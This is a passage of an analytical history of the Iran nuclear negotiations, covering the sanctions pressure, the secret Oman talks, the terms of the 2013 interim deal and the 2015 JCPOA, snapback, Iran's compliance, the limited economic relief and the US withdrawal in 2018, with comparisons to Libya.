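In September 2009 Western governments revealed that Iran had built another secret enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. This helped the United States win votes in June 2010 for UN Resolution 1929, which was much tougher than earlier resolutions. It banned sales of conventional arms to Iran and for the first time required states to restrict financial dealings with the country. The resolution also linked Iran's oil revenue to its nuclear work, and the European Union later used that language to justify an oil embargo.

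Iran needed buyers, insured tankers and banks willing to handle the payments in order to earn money from oil. The EU embargo of 2012 removed the European buyers. According to Eizenstat, in *How MIT experts helped Obama broker the 2015 Iran nuclear deal*, Washington also persuaded Saudi Arabia to pump more oil and helped China, India, Japan and South Korea find other suppliers. Another American law, in January 2013, targeted shipping and its insurers.

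The banking measures probably did as much harm. Congress threatened to shut foreign banks out of the United States if they dealt with Iran's central bank, which handled the oil money. In March 2012 the EU had Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, and froze the central bank's European assets. A US law passed in August 2012 then trapped the revenue from the oil Iran could still sell. If an Indian refinery bought a cargo, the payment had to stay in an account in India, where Iran could spend it on Indian goods but could not bring it home. Billions of dollars built up in these escrow accounts, and Washington could later release the money in instalments.

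Iran's crude exports fell by half between 2011 and 2013. The economy shrank by 9 per cent from 2012 to 2014, the rial lost 56 per cent of its value, and inflation reached 40 per cent.

Sanctions did not cause all of this damage. Pauly writes that economic mismanagement made it worse, but he does not estimate by how much. The lost oil sales are the easiest part to attribute to sanctions. Iran's exports halved just as the embargo and banking rules took effect, even though oil cost more than $100 a barrel until the autumn of 2014, which gave Iran a strong reason to sell as much as it could. Inflation and the fall of the rial are harder to attribute, because a government's own mistakes can cause both. Analysts estimated in 2015 that the economy was 10 to 15 per cent smaller than it would have been without sanctions. But they based this on the growth trend before 2012, so the estimate includes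 the effects of anything else that went wrong afterwards.

The military threat became more specific over the same period. The United States moved aircraft into the Gulf region where Iran could see them, and made it known that it had a 30,000-pound bomb that could threaten Fordow. Jake Sullivan, then an adviser to Vice-President Biden, told Pauly that Obama himself began to speak in detail in late 2012 about his willingness to strike. Sullivan also recalled that the Iranians asked for a promise that the United States would not attack, and perhaps for wording that covered Israel, but they never got a binding promise.

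### The secret talks in Oman

In 2009 Iran arrested three American hikers near the Iraqi border, and Sultan Qaboos of Oman used his contacts in Tehran to free them. John Kerry, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, concluded that Qaboos could get results in Tehran. He met Qaboos in December 2011 to discuss secret talks with Iran on its nuclear programme.

Khamenei had authorised direct talks as early as that year, according to Al-Monitor's *Inside the secret US-Iran diplomacy that sealed nuke deal* (2015). The most detailed Iranian account comes from Ali Akbar Salehi, the foreign minister at the time, in a 2015 newspaper interview reported in Esfandiari's *Senior Iranian Official Reveals Details About Secret Talks With U.S.* (2015). Salehi said Khamenei's envoys were to discuss only the nuclear issue, seek quick results and press for Iran's right to enrich. Obama also wanted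 to keep to the nuclear issue and thought a deal would be impossible without some enrichment in Iran, according to a passage from William Burns's memoir in the Washington Examiner's *Biden CIA pick led secret 'back channel' negotiations for Iran deal*.

Sullivan told the Harvard Kennedy School that he went to Oman in 2012 for the first secret meeting. The Iranians there insisted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a right to enrich, while the Americans held that Iran could only import enriched uranium. The World's *Things That Go Boom* (2019) recounts that Sullivan went to Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, in Mongolia and told her how far apart the two sides were. Salehi recalled that opponents in Tehran then dismissed the Americans as not serious, and that the United States asked to wait until after its November election.

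Burns, who had negotiated with Libya a decade earlier, led the American team to the next meeting, in March 2013. According to Eizenstat, Burns had instructions to say that the United States was open to limited enrichment and did not seek to change Iran's regime. The Iranian envoy, Ali Asghar Khaji, demanded formal recognition of a right to enrich, which Burns would not give. Khaji also objected to American talk of carrots and sticks, saying "Iranians are not donkeys!"

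Pauly dates the enrichment offer to August 2013, when Washington said that it would consider "very limited" enrichment under close monitoring. Salehi's account supports an earlier date of March, at least for an informal signal. He said that after the second meeting Qaboos wrote to Ahmadinejad that the American representative had recognised Iran's right to enrich. Qaboos may have overstated a willingness to tolerate enrichment as recognition of a right, and Salehi wrongly recalled Burns attending the first meeting as well. But if Burns did raise the idea in March, Washington had begun to soften its position before Iran had a new president.

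Khamenei's office stopped the talks until after that election. Hassan Rouhani won in June on a promise to seek sanctions relief. He had been Iran's nuclear negotiator ten years before, and he blamed the country's troubles on how its leaders had handled the nuclear issue. During the campaign he said, "It's good to have centrifuges running, provided people's lives and sustenance are also spinning." When Salehi told him about the Oman channel, Rouhani could hardly believe it. He and Obama exchanged letters in early August, and American officials told Al-Monitor (2013) that the talks then gained momentum.

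Iran also changed its negotiators. In *An Interview with Ambassador William J. Burns on Iranian-American Negotiations* (2016), Burns recalled that the envoys he met under Ahmadinejad were cautious and seemed to have authority only to explore. Rouhani's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, sent two experienced deputies who could bargain. By October they and the Americans had a draft agreement. According to The New Daily's *How it happened* (2013), Washington had told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the channel only in September, and then informed the other five powers.

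### The interim deal as a trial

Burns planned to negotiate in two stages because he thought it was impossible to reach a full agreement in one step. The first stage ended in Geneva on 24 November 2013 with the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA). For six months Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, begin getting rid of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent and install no new centrifuges. It could keep enriching to lower levels. In return the United States would impose no new nuclear sanctions and would release $4.2 billion of frozen oil revenue, less than the $18 billion the Iranians had asked for.

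The limit on 20 per cent uranium mattered more than it may seem. In the earlier example of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 992 to reach weapons grade. It has already removed 965 of them by the time it reaches 20 per cent enrichment.

The JPOA also let each side see whether the other kept its word. Critics had predicted that Iran would cheat and that the sanctions would collapse, but Burns noted that neither happened. How much Iran could learn about American honesty from the release of the money depends on how likely a dishonest government would have been to release it too. Suppose Iran initially put the chance that Washington was honest at 0.5, and the chance that a dishonest government would release the money at 0.4. Once the money arrived, Iran should have raised its estimate of honesty to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.71. But if a dishonest government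 would have paid such a small sum with a probability of 0.9, the estimate rises only to about 0.53.

Making the payments was politically difficult for Obama, since senators from both parties were pushing for new sanctions that would have broken the JPOA. That difficulty made the payments better evidence of his intentions, but Iran could learn very little from them about his successor.

The two sides extended the JPOA in July and again in November 2014, and the money released had reached $7 billion by then. In the second stage, the United States mainly wanted a breakout time of at least one year, which it thought was long enough to detect an attempt to build a bomb and destroy the facilities. American scientists calculated breakout time from the number of centrifuges and the stock of enriched uranium, so the bargaining became technical. Iran brought in Salehi and the United States brought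 in its energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, both of them scientists. They had both been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and got on well. The negotiators agreed on a framework in the spring of 2015 and finished the full agreement, the JCPOA, in Vienna on 14 July.

### Making relief believable

The United States had been imposing sanctions on Iran since 1979 over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as the nuclear programme, and had not designed them to be lifted separately. Gary Samore, Obama's former arms control coordinator, told Pauly that Washington had been "thicketing" them for decades. The Iranians feared that the United States would lift a nuclear sanction and then reimpose it over terrorism.

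When Washington and the EU cut off Iran's central bank, they stressed its role in money laundering, though Samore admitted that the measure was "of course" aimed at the nuclear programme. Iran was unlikely to accept any deal that left the bank isolated, so the negotiators kept the money-laundering designation but agreed to release the bank's foreign assets and reconnect it to SWIFT. Earlier UN resolutions had punished Iran for missiles and nuclear work together, so the negotiators drafted a new resolution that ended the old sanctions but kept restrictions on missiles. Its wording was the last thing they settled in Vienna. Iran also insisted on annexes that named the people and companies due for relief, and on a clause against reimposing the same sanctions for other reasons.

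Congress was the next obstacle, because it had written most of the American sanctions into law. Obama could suspend many of them by waiver, but Congress could pass new ones. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could undo an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The administration did not have the 67 Senate votes that a treaty requires. It worked with leading senators on a law that let Congress review the deal but left it standing unless Congress voted to disapprove it. Obama could veto a disapproval, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so he needed the support of only 34 senators or about a third of the House. An earlier draft of the law would have made him certify regularly that Iran did not support terrorism, which would have tied the nuclear dispute to the dispute over terrorism again.

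The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed in May 2015 by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Robert Einhorn, who had helped design the sanctions, thought it practically guaranteed that the deal would take effect. But the law did not bind the next president, and Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, recalled that the Iranians had asked what would happen if a Republican won, and that the Americans had answered that agreements tend to last and that a president who broke this one would face criticism around the world.

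Israel could have ended the talks with an air strike. In November 2010 its senior ministers considered a plan of attack, but the army's chief of staff said Israel was not ready. Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, kept the idea under discussion. The Obama administration refused Israel the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it needed, and showed Israeli officials its own plans for a strike so that they would leave the job to the United States. In 2012 it also sent many senior visitors, reasoning that Israel would not attack while one of them was in the country. By the middle of that year the Israeli debate had largely died down.

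Pauly argues that Iran entered talks only after the danger of an Israeli strike had passed, which is hard to explain if threats alone moved it. The dates support this only in part. Khamenei had authorised talks in 2011, when the danger was near its height, and Iranian envoys first met Sullivan in mid-2012, just as it was fading. Iran made its concessions later, in the autumn of 2013, but by then the American threat had grown. Colin Kahl, another adviser to Biden, told Pauly that the Iranians assumed Israel would attack only with American permission. If so, Washington's efforts to restrain Israel may have reassured them more about American intentions than about Israel.

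Confessing to past weapons work posed the same problem for Iran that had worried Qaddafi. In November 2011 the IAEA published a long account of what it suspected, including the AMAD Plan and explosives tests at the Parchin military site. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) records that ten rounds of talks on these questions between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no concrete results. The agency wanted every suspicion resolved before it ended its investigation.

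The six powers settled for much less. Iran let the IAEA take environmental samples at Parchin but never admitted to a weapons programme. In its final assessment, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. American officials saw little to gain from a confession because they believed they already had the facts. "We knew, and they knew that we knew," Sullivan told Pauly. Libya, by contrast, had to admit to its nuclear weapons programme.

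Pauly tested the claim about American knowledge against the files that Israel stole in 2018, and found mostly details of activities that the IAEA had already described. The files also showed more foreign help and more foreign warhead designs than outsiders had known about. This is good evidence that the enforcing states could safely stop pursuing the matter. It is weaker evidence that Iran felt reassured, because no public record shows that the Americans showed their intelligence to the Iranians, as Kappes had done with the Libyans.

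### Sanctions, centrifuges and elections

Burns believed that by early 2013 sanctions had given Washington the leverage it needed. Rouhani's campaign supports this view, and Eizenstat reports that Rouhani persuaded Khamenei to negotiate by warning that without relief the unrest of 2009 might return. The economic pain was also worst shortly before Iran made concessions. But Khamenei had authorised talks before the EU embargo and the SWIFT cutoff, so these measures cannot explain why the talks began, though they may explain why Iran was willing to make concessions.

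Pauly considers severe sanctions necessary for the bargain but not sufficient. His best evidence is that after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran expanded its enrichment even though its oil exports fell below their previous low. The comparison is imperfect because Iran had just seen Washington break an agreement, which raised q, the chance of punishment after compliance. The effect of that experience is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that had changed since 2013. But the later episode at least rules out the idea that a certain amount of economic pain makes Iran concede regardless of other conditions.

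Another explanation is that Washington gave way because Iran had built too many centrifuges for anyone to demand zero. The centrifuge counts come from IAEA inspections. The Jewish Press (2013) quotes the figures for May 2007, and Albright and Shire's *IAEA Report on Iran* (2009) gives those for June 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* covers January 2010, and a later paper by the institute (2011) covers October 2011. For August 2013, the IAEA gives the number installed and the Arms Control Association gives the number enriching.

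| Date | Centrifuges installed at Natanz (main plant) | Centrifuges enriching |
|---|---|---|
| May 2007 | 1,640 | 1,312 |
| June 2009 | 7,052 | 4,920 |
| January 2010 | 6,724 | 3,772 |
| October 2011 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 |
| August 2013 | 16,424 | about 10,200 (including Fordow) |

Iran first ran a small pilot plant at Natanz in October 2003, the month it agreed to suspend enrichment. The main plant opened in 2007 and Fordow in 2011. The dip in early 2010 probably reflects Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Eizenstat attributes it to the United States and Israel. The virus delayed Iran only briefly. By August 2013, in addition to the centrifuges at the main plant, Iran had 2,710 at Fordow and 328 producing enriched uranium at the pilot plant, for a total of nearly 19,500.

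This growth affected American thinking. In an April 2015 article republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Burns wrote that the United States could not "wish or bomb away" what Iran had learned. Obama thought air strikes would delay the programme by three years at most and drive it underground. Biden thought the United States had to choose between bombing Iran, living with an Iranian bomb and accepting limited enrichment.

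The six powers had offered Iran the prospect of enrichment in 2006, before its main enrichment plant had opened, and Iran had refused. Nephew told Pauly that they repeated the idea in 2008 and it "didn't change things for five years". Pauly therefore gives little weight to the American concession of 2013, perhaps too little. In 2006 Iran would have had to stop all enrichment first and trust that permission would come later, whereas under the JPOA it kept enriching throughout the talks. A government that doubts American promises would see a large difference between the two offers. The six powers found it hard to demand a full suspension again because Iran had built more centrifuges.

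The concession also lowered V, the term in the earlier formula for the value of what the target has to give up. Under a demand for zero enrichment, V included the whole programme, while a demand for limits excluded the part Iran could keep. Less pressure or a less believable assurance would then have been enough for Iran to accept.

Iran was not moving towards a bomb as fast as its centrifuges allowed. Nearly half of those it had installed by August 2013 were idle. It was also turning much of its uranium enriched to 20 per cent into powder, which kept the stock below the amount needed for one weapon. Iran may have installed the idle centrifuges as bargaining chips, or it may have had trouble running them; the inspectors' counts are consistent with either.

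Khamenei decided to talk while Ahmadinejad was still president, so Rouhani's election, the most popular explanation, fits the faster pace of 2013 but does not explain the decision itself. Khamenei had the final say both before and after the election. Burns thought it may even have helped that Washington approached Iran under Ahmadinejad, because Khamenei was then less likely to suspect that the Americans were exploiting a moderate president. The two sides reached an interim deal within three months of the first meeting between Rouhani's negotiators and Burns, while the previous year had produced two meetings and a quarrel. Elections also delayed the talks, which stopped for the American vote in 2012 and again for the Iranian one in 2013. Rouhani won partly because voters were tired of sanctions, so his victory was to some extent a result of the pressure.

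Pauly's own explanation is that the bargain became possible once Iran believed it would get sanctions relief. This explanation depends heavily on interviews with American officials who had worked on the deal and wanted to defend it. Khamenei's public statements suggest that he doubted Iran would get that relief. In April 2015, after the negotiators had agreed on the framework, he told Iranian officials not to trust the other side's promises, because once the other side had what it wanted, "they will laugh at you". Qaddafi had said almost the same thing to his foreign minister in 2003.

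Khamenei nevertheless let the deal go ahead. He may have expected sanctions relief at first, even if he doubted it would last, and Iran could reverse much of what it conceded. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* notes that Iran had more than 18,000 first-generation centrifuges in November 2013 and put all but 5,060 of them into storage under the final deal. The centrifuges stayed in Iran, whereas Libya's centrifuge parts had left the country within weeks of its announcement.

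## What did Iran and the six powers exchange in the 2015 deal?

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections, some for 25 years or longer. In return, the six powers and the European Union lifted most of the sanctions they had imposed over the programme. The Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015) on 20 July 2015, six days after the parties finished it.

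Most of Iran's obligations ran from 16 January 2016, the day sanctions relief began, but the UN deadlines were counted from 18 October 2015, when the deal formally took effect.

| Who | Commitment | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all first-generation and all at Natanz | January 2016 | January 2026 |
| Iran | No enrichment above 3.67 per cent | January 2016 | January 2031 |
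| Iran | At most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride | January 2016 | January 2031 |
| Iran | No uranium at Fordow | January 2016 | January 2031 |
| Iran | Original core of the Arak reactor disabled | Before relief | Permanent |
| Iran | IAEA monitoring of centrifuge parts and uranium mills | January 2016 | 2036 (parts), 2041 (mills) |
| UN | Earlier sanctions resolutions ended, subject to snapback | January 2016 | Snapback lapses in October 2025 |
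| UN | Limits on arms and missile trade kept | January 2016 | October 2020 (arms), October 2023 (missiles) |
| EU | Oil embargo and most financial sanctions ended | January 2016 | No end date |
| US | Secondary sanctions on oil, banking and shipping waived | January 2016 | President to seek permanent repeal by October 2023 |

### Iran's side of the bargain

Iran had nearly 19,500 centrifuges before the talks, and the deal let it keep 6,104 installed. Of these, 5,060 were at Natanz and 1,044 were at Fordow, where Iran was not allowed to use them to enrich uranium. The surplus machines were stored at Natanz under IAEA monitoring, and Iran could remove them only to replace broken ones. Iran could test small numbers of more advanced models, but for its two newest designs it had to recombine the enriched and depleted uranium, so the tests produced no enriched uranium it could keep. After eight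 years it could start building up to 200 a year of each of those two models, at first without the rotors they need to work.

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium fell much further. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, put it at about 10,000 kilograms before the deal. Iran shipped most of it to Russia on 28 December 2015 and was entitled to natural uranium in exchange.

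A reactor that Iran was building at Arak offered a second route to a bomb, through plutonium. It could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*. Iran had to remove the reactor's core vessel and fill its openings with concrete. Foreign partners would then help it build a different reactor on the site. The preliminary design in the JCPOA would produce about a kilogram of plutonium in each 250-day cycle, and the IAEA counts eight kilograms as enough for one bomb. Iran also promised to send the spent fuel abroad for as long as the reactor ran, and to extract no plutonium from spent fuel for 15 years.

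Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places a government has not declared. It would apply the protocol provisionally and ask its parliament to ratify it after eight years. Monitoring uranium mills and centrifuge parts made a secret programme harder, because Iran would have needed a second, hidden supply of uranium and centrifuges.

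If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on access. If they couldn't agree, a Joint Commission of the six powers, the EU and Iran had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Decisions needed five of the eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Perkovich and colleagues thought it very unlikely that Iran could hide work with nuclear material in 24 days, because uranium leaves traces. They were less confident about tests of detonators and other work that involves no uranium.

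### What Iran received

Iran received mostly sanctions relief rather than new benefits. The Security Council ended the provisions of its earlier resolutions but kept limits on trade in conventional arms and missile technology. The EU ended its embargo on Iranian oil and most of its sanctions on banking, insurance and shipping, which let many Iranian banks reconnect to SWIFT.

The United States gave less, agreeing under the JCPOA to stop applying nuclear-related sanctions "directed towards non-U.S. persons". A refinery in India could again buy Iranian oil without risking American penalties, and Iran could use the money from earlier sales held in foreign accounts. But the United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, missiles and human rights, as well as its embargo on trade with Iran, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food and for foreign companies owned by Americans.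 Congress had not repealed the nuclear sanctions laws, so the president had to keep renewing the waivers that suspended them.

The US Treasury estimated that Iran had more than $100 billion in restricted reserves abroad, but that it could freely use only about half once sanctions were lifted. Iran had already committed some of the rest to Chinese projects or lent it to borrowers who were unlikely to repay. The reserves were Iran's own money, mostly from oil, so calling them a payment for the deal is misleading, but Iran could not have spent them freely while the sanctions lasted.

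The new benefits were modest. They included help with the Arak reactor, fuel for the research reactor in Tehran and a Russian partnership at Fordow to make isotopes for medicine and industry.

### Who had to act first?

Iran had to take its main nuclear steps before it received most of the sanctions relief. On 18 October 2015 the United States issued waivers that would take effect once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. Over the next three months Iran removed centrifuges, shipped uranium abroad and disabled the core of the Arak reactor. The IAEA confirmed this in *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued on 16 January, and UN, EU and American relief began the same day.

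Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini accepted in *Implementation Day Report* that the limits were in place, but complained that the IAEA had produced little more than a checklist, with few details of how Iran had met each requirement.

Signing the waivers early gave Iran some assurance, because the president would have had to revoke a published order to withhold the relief. Iran still took a risk. If relief had not arrived, it could have reinstalled its centrifuges fairly soon, but replacing the uranium it had sent to Russia or the reactor core it had filled with concrete would have taken much longer. The enforcing states later took the risk that Iran would break the deal after receiving relief. They could stop Iran from earning more, but no one could refreeze the money it had already brought home.

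### How the limits lengthened breakout time

American officials put Iran's breakout time in 2013 at two to three months. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in February 2016 that it had grown to about a year. Officials expected it to stay that long for at least ten years.

Cutting the number of centrifuges from 19,500 to 5,060 left Iran with about a quarter of its capacity. By itself, that would make the same work take nearly four times as long, or about eight to twelve months instead of two to three. This rough estimate is too high if many of the idle centrifuges did not work, and it ignores the chance that Iran would bring stored ones back into use.

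The deal also limited Iran's stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent. That amount contains roughly 200 kilograms of uranium, of which about 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. To make a bomb, Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium and repeat the slow early part of the enrichment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the low-enriched stock Iran held in January 2014 would have yielded material for as many as eight bombs after further enrichment.

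Washington had insisted on a breakout time of a year so that it could detect a breakout and respond in time. The old breakout time of about three months would have been too short. Under the deal's procedures, a dispute over access to a suspected site could take 24 days and restoring UN sanctions another 65, for a total of 89 days. With a year, the enforcing states would still have had around nine months for renewed sanctions to work or for a military response. Nine months may still have been too short for sanctions, since well over a year passed between the EU oil embargo and the interim deal.

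The one-year estimate assumes that Iran would use its known plants. Clapper said in 2015 that Iran was more likely to use secret ones. If it did, the time available would depend on how soon inspectors or spies found them.

### How snapback worked

The enforcing states worried that Iran would cheat once the sanctions had gone and that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Snapback removed that veto. A government that believed Iran was breaking the deal could bring back the UN sanctions as follows:

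1. It took its complaint to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to settle it.
2. The foreign ministers then had another 15 days. During that time, or instead of it, a three-member board could give a non-binding opinion.
3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining government was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
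5. If the Council did not pass that resolution, the old sanctions returned at the end of the thirtieth day.

Normally a permanent member can veto new sanctions. Under this procedure, the Council would vote on whether to continue the relief, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution. If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, so members could not keep the sanctions from returning by delaying. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025.

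Resolution 2231 also protected companies from the retroactive application of restored sanctions to contracts they had already signed, but only if the work was consistent with both the deal and the earlier resolutions. This protection was weak because the earlier resolutions had imposed the sanctions that would be returning.

In the earlier formula, snapback raised p, the chance that Iran would be punished if it defied the limits. But, as in Pauly's assurance dilemma, it also raised q, the chance that Iran would be punished if it complied. The complaining government decided for itself what counted as significant non-performance, so a permanent member could bring back UN sanctions even if the other members thought that Iran was keeping its word.

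Iran could use the same complaints procedure but could not impose an equivalent penalty. If it notified the Security Council that the United States was withholding relief, the resulting vote could only keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted or restore them. Iran's only comparable protection was to reduce its own compliance. The JCPOA recorded its statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments "in whole or in part". This threat gave enforcing states that valued the nuclear limits a reason to keep their promises, but it gave Iran little protection against a US president who valued the limits less than the sanctions.

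### Neither a treaty nor a security guarantee

The JCPOA contained no security guarantee. Both sides reaffirmed the principles of the UN Charter and promised to act in good faith, but the United States did not pledge to defend Iran or to refrain from attacking it.

The US Senate also never approved the deal as a treaty. Under the review law of May 2015, Congress had until 17 September to reject it. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving it, but supporters in the Senate prevented a final vote on a resolution of disapproval, so the deal went ahead without congressional approval. Iran's parliament approved it in October, and Khamenei then accepted it while repeating that he distrusted American intentions.

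The American promises were cautious. The United States would make "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and its administration would not reimpose the sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". Senior officials on both sides were to support the deal in public, but a footnote limited the American promise to administration officials. The negotiators knew that Obama could not commit Congress. The Security Council's endorsement did not solve this problem, because Resolution 2231 only "urges" countries to carry out the deal, although it made the snapback procedure and the remaining restrictions binding.

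### Did Iran comply?

The IAEA reported regularly from 2016 to 2018 that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018, Iran had 120.3 tonnes of heavy water, the coolant for the Arak reactor, and 123.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, well under the 300-kilogram limit.

Cortright, in *Assessing The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Iran Deal*, writes that Iran complied fully, but there were two small lapses, in February and November 2016, when its heavy water rose above 130 tonnes. Each time, Iran exported the excess. The JCPOA gave 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs, which left some room to argue over whether it was a strict limit. The Joint Commission also agreed not to count some enriched uranium that Iran could not easily recover, such as traces in waste.

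Trump said in October 2017 that Iran had committed "multiple violations". Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, replied that Iran was carrying out its commitments and that inspectors had reached every site they needed to visit. Trump's own officials largely agreed with Amano. Rex Tillerson, his first secretary of state, had certified Iran's compliance in July. When Trump withheld the next certification, Tillerson gave Congress a different reason in his letter, that continued sanctions relief was not proportionate to what Iran had done. Tillerson's successor, Mike Pompeo, told senators in April 2018 that he had seen no evidence of a breach.

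This record is strongest for things inspectors could count or measure. Proving that Iran had no secret programme was harder. The IAEA usually needs five to seven years to reach that conclusion for a country with a complex nuclear industry, and it had not done so for Iran by May 2018.

### How much relief arrived?

Iran's oil exports recovered quickly. The interim deal had allowed Iran to export about 1.1 million barrels of crude a day, and by early 2018 it was selling more than two million. Its central bank reported that the economy grew 12.5 per cent in the year to March 2017, but only 3.3 per cent outside the oil sector. Much of that growth was a one-time gain from restarting wells that sanctions had left idle.

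Foreign investment was more disappointing. According to UN figures, foreign companies invested about $2 billion in Iran in 2015, $3.4 billion in 2016 and $5 billion in 2017. Rouhani had said that Iran needed $30 billion to $50 billion a year. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract in July 2017. Iran's national airline ordered 180 Airbus and Boeing jets, but only three Airbuses and no Boeings had arrived by May 2018.

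Finance was one of the main obstacles. Small European banks handled some Iranian payments, but most large ones refused. The large banks could legally deal with many Iranian customers, but dollar payments normally pass through a bank in New York, and American banks still could not handle Iranian business. A European bank therefore had to keep dollars and its own American staff out of every part of a transaction. It also had to make sure that its customer had no hidden link to the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian military force that controls many businesses and remained under US sanctions. Iran's weak controls on money laundering made this difficult.

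The possible penalties were far larger than the profits. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A hypothetical bank might expect to earn $5 million a year from Iranian customers and estimate a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine. The expected fine would be $10 million, twice the profit, even before the cost of checking customers.

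In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to encourage them to do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, answered in *The Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing so. He had previously run the US Treasury's campaign to cut Iran off from foreign banks. He objected that Washington was asking European banks to do business that it still barred American banks from doing.

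Iranian officials complained that the United States was breaking its promise not to obstruct normal trade. American officials replied that they had lifted the sanctions they had agreed to lift and could not force private banks to lend. Both sides were partly right, because the banks were wary both of Iran's own financial system and of American penalties that Washington had designed to frighten them. Trump's election increased their doubts, since he had threatened to abandon the deal and a loan for an oilfield might take ten years to repay.

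### Objections to the deal

Critics objected most strongly to the limits expiring. After ten years Iran could begin to install better centrifuges, and after 15 it could enrich to any level and hold as much uranium as it liked. Tillerson said the deal only delayed Iran's "goal of becoming a nuclear state". Obama had acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could fall almost to zero in the deal's later years.

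Supporters replied that some restrictions had no end date. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and the deal permanently banned certain work on designing them, such as computer models of a nuclear explosion. Iran would also remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors in the country. But a promise is easier to break once the means are available, and Perkovich and colleagues noted that Iran had to begin ratifying the Additional Protocol but did not have to finish. A stronger reply is that the realistic alternative in 2015 was probably a programme with no agreed limits, which force could only have set back for a few years. Whether 10 to 15 years of limits was worth what the six powers gave in return depends on what one thinks would have happened next. The deal would have given both sides time to negotiate another one, but it did not require them to.

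Critics also complained that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. In 2010 the Security Council had required Iran to stop work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, but Resolution 2231 only "called upon" it not to work on missiles designed to carry them. Trump's officials argued that sanctions relief also gave Iran more money for its allies in the region.

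Defenders answered that an Iran with nuclear weapons would be more dangerous in all these disputes, and that the United States had kept separate sanctions for them. In July 2017 Congress passed a law requiring more of those sanctions. Adding missiles to the deal would also have required offering Iran more in return. Iran had relied on missiles since its war with Iraq, so V in the formula, the value of what it had to give up, would have been larger. But the critics were right that once Iran could sell oil freely, no one could stop it from spending some of the money on its armed forces.

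Perkovich and colleagues argued that as trade revived, other countries would have more to lose by restoring sanctions, and a stronger Iranian economy would suffer less if they did. Snapback could restore the legal prohibitions, but they might hurt Iran less than they had in 2012.

In January 2018 Trump said he would stop waiving sanctions unless the Europeans agreed to fix the deal. His administration wanted a new American law that would restore sanctions if Iran's breakout time ever fell below a year or if Iran refused prompt inspections at any site. The law would also treat long-range missiles as inseparable from nuclear weapons. American officials met their British, French and German counterparts several times but didn't reach an agreement that satisfied him. On 8 May he announced that the United States was leaving the deal. *The Aftermath of US Withdrawal from the Iran Agreement* (Federation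 of American Scientists, 2018) quotes a passage saying that the administration could have used the deal's own procedures to stop carrying out its commitments, but chose simply to reimpose American sanctions.

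## Were the promises to Libya and Iran kept?

Iran had received American sanctions relief for less than 28 months when Trump left the deal. Libya kept its rewards for almost seven years, and the enforcing states had delivered most of them before they turned on Qaddafi in 2011.

### What Libya received

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January–March 2004 | American and British teams ship out nuclear equipment and missile parts |
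| April 2004 | The United States lifts most of its trade sanctions |
| June 2004 | American diplomats open a liaison office in Tripoli |
| September 2004 | The last equipment bought from Khan has left Libya; Bush ends the remaining trade sanctions and unfreezes Libyan assets |
| October 2004 | The EU lifts its arms embargo |
| May 2006 | The United States restores full diplomatic relations |
| June 2006 | The United States takes Libya off its terrorism list; Britain and Libya sign a letter renouncing force |
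| October 2007 | The UN General Assembly elects Libya to the Security Council |

The main easing of American sanctions came in April 2004, about four months after Libya's announcement. Bush ended the remaining trade sanctions on 20 September 2004, when he signed Executive Order 13357. Pauly dates the main easing to 23 April 2005, which is a year too late.

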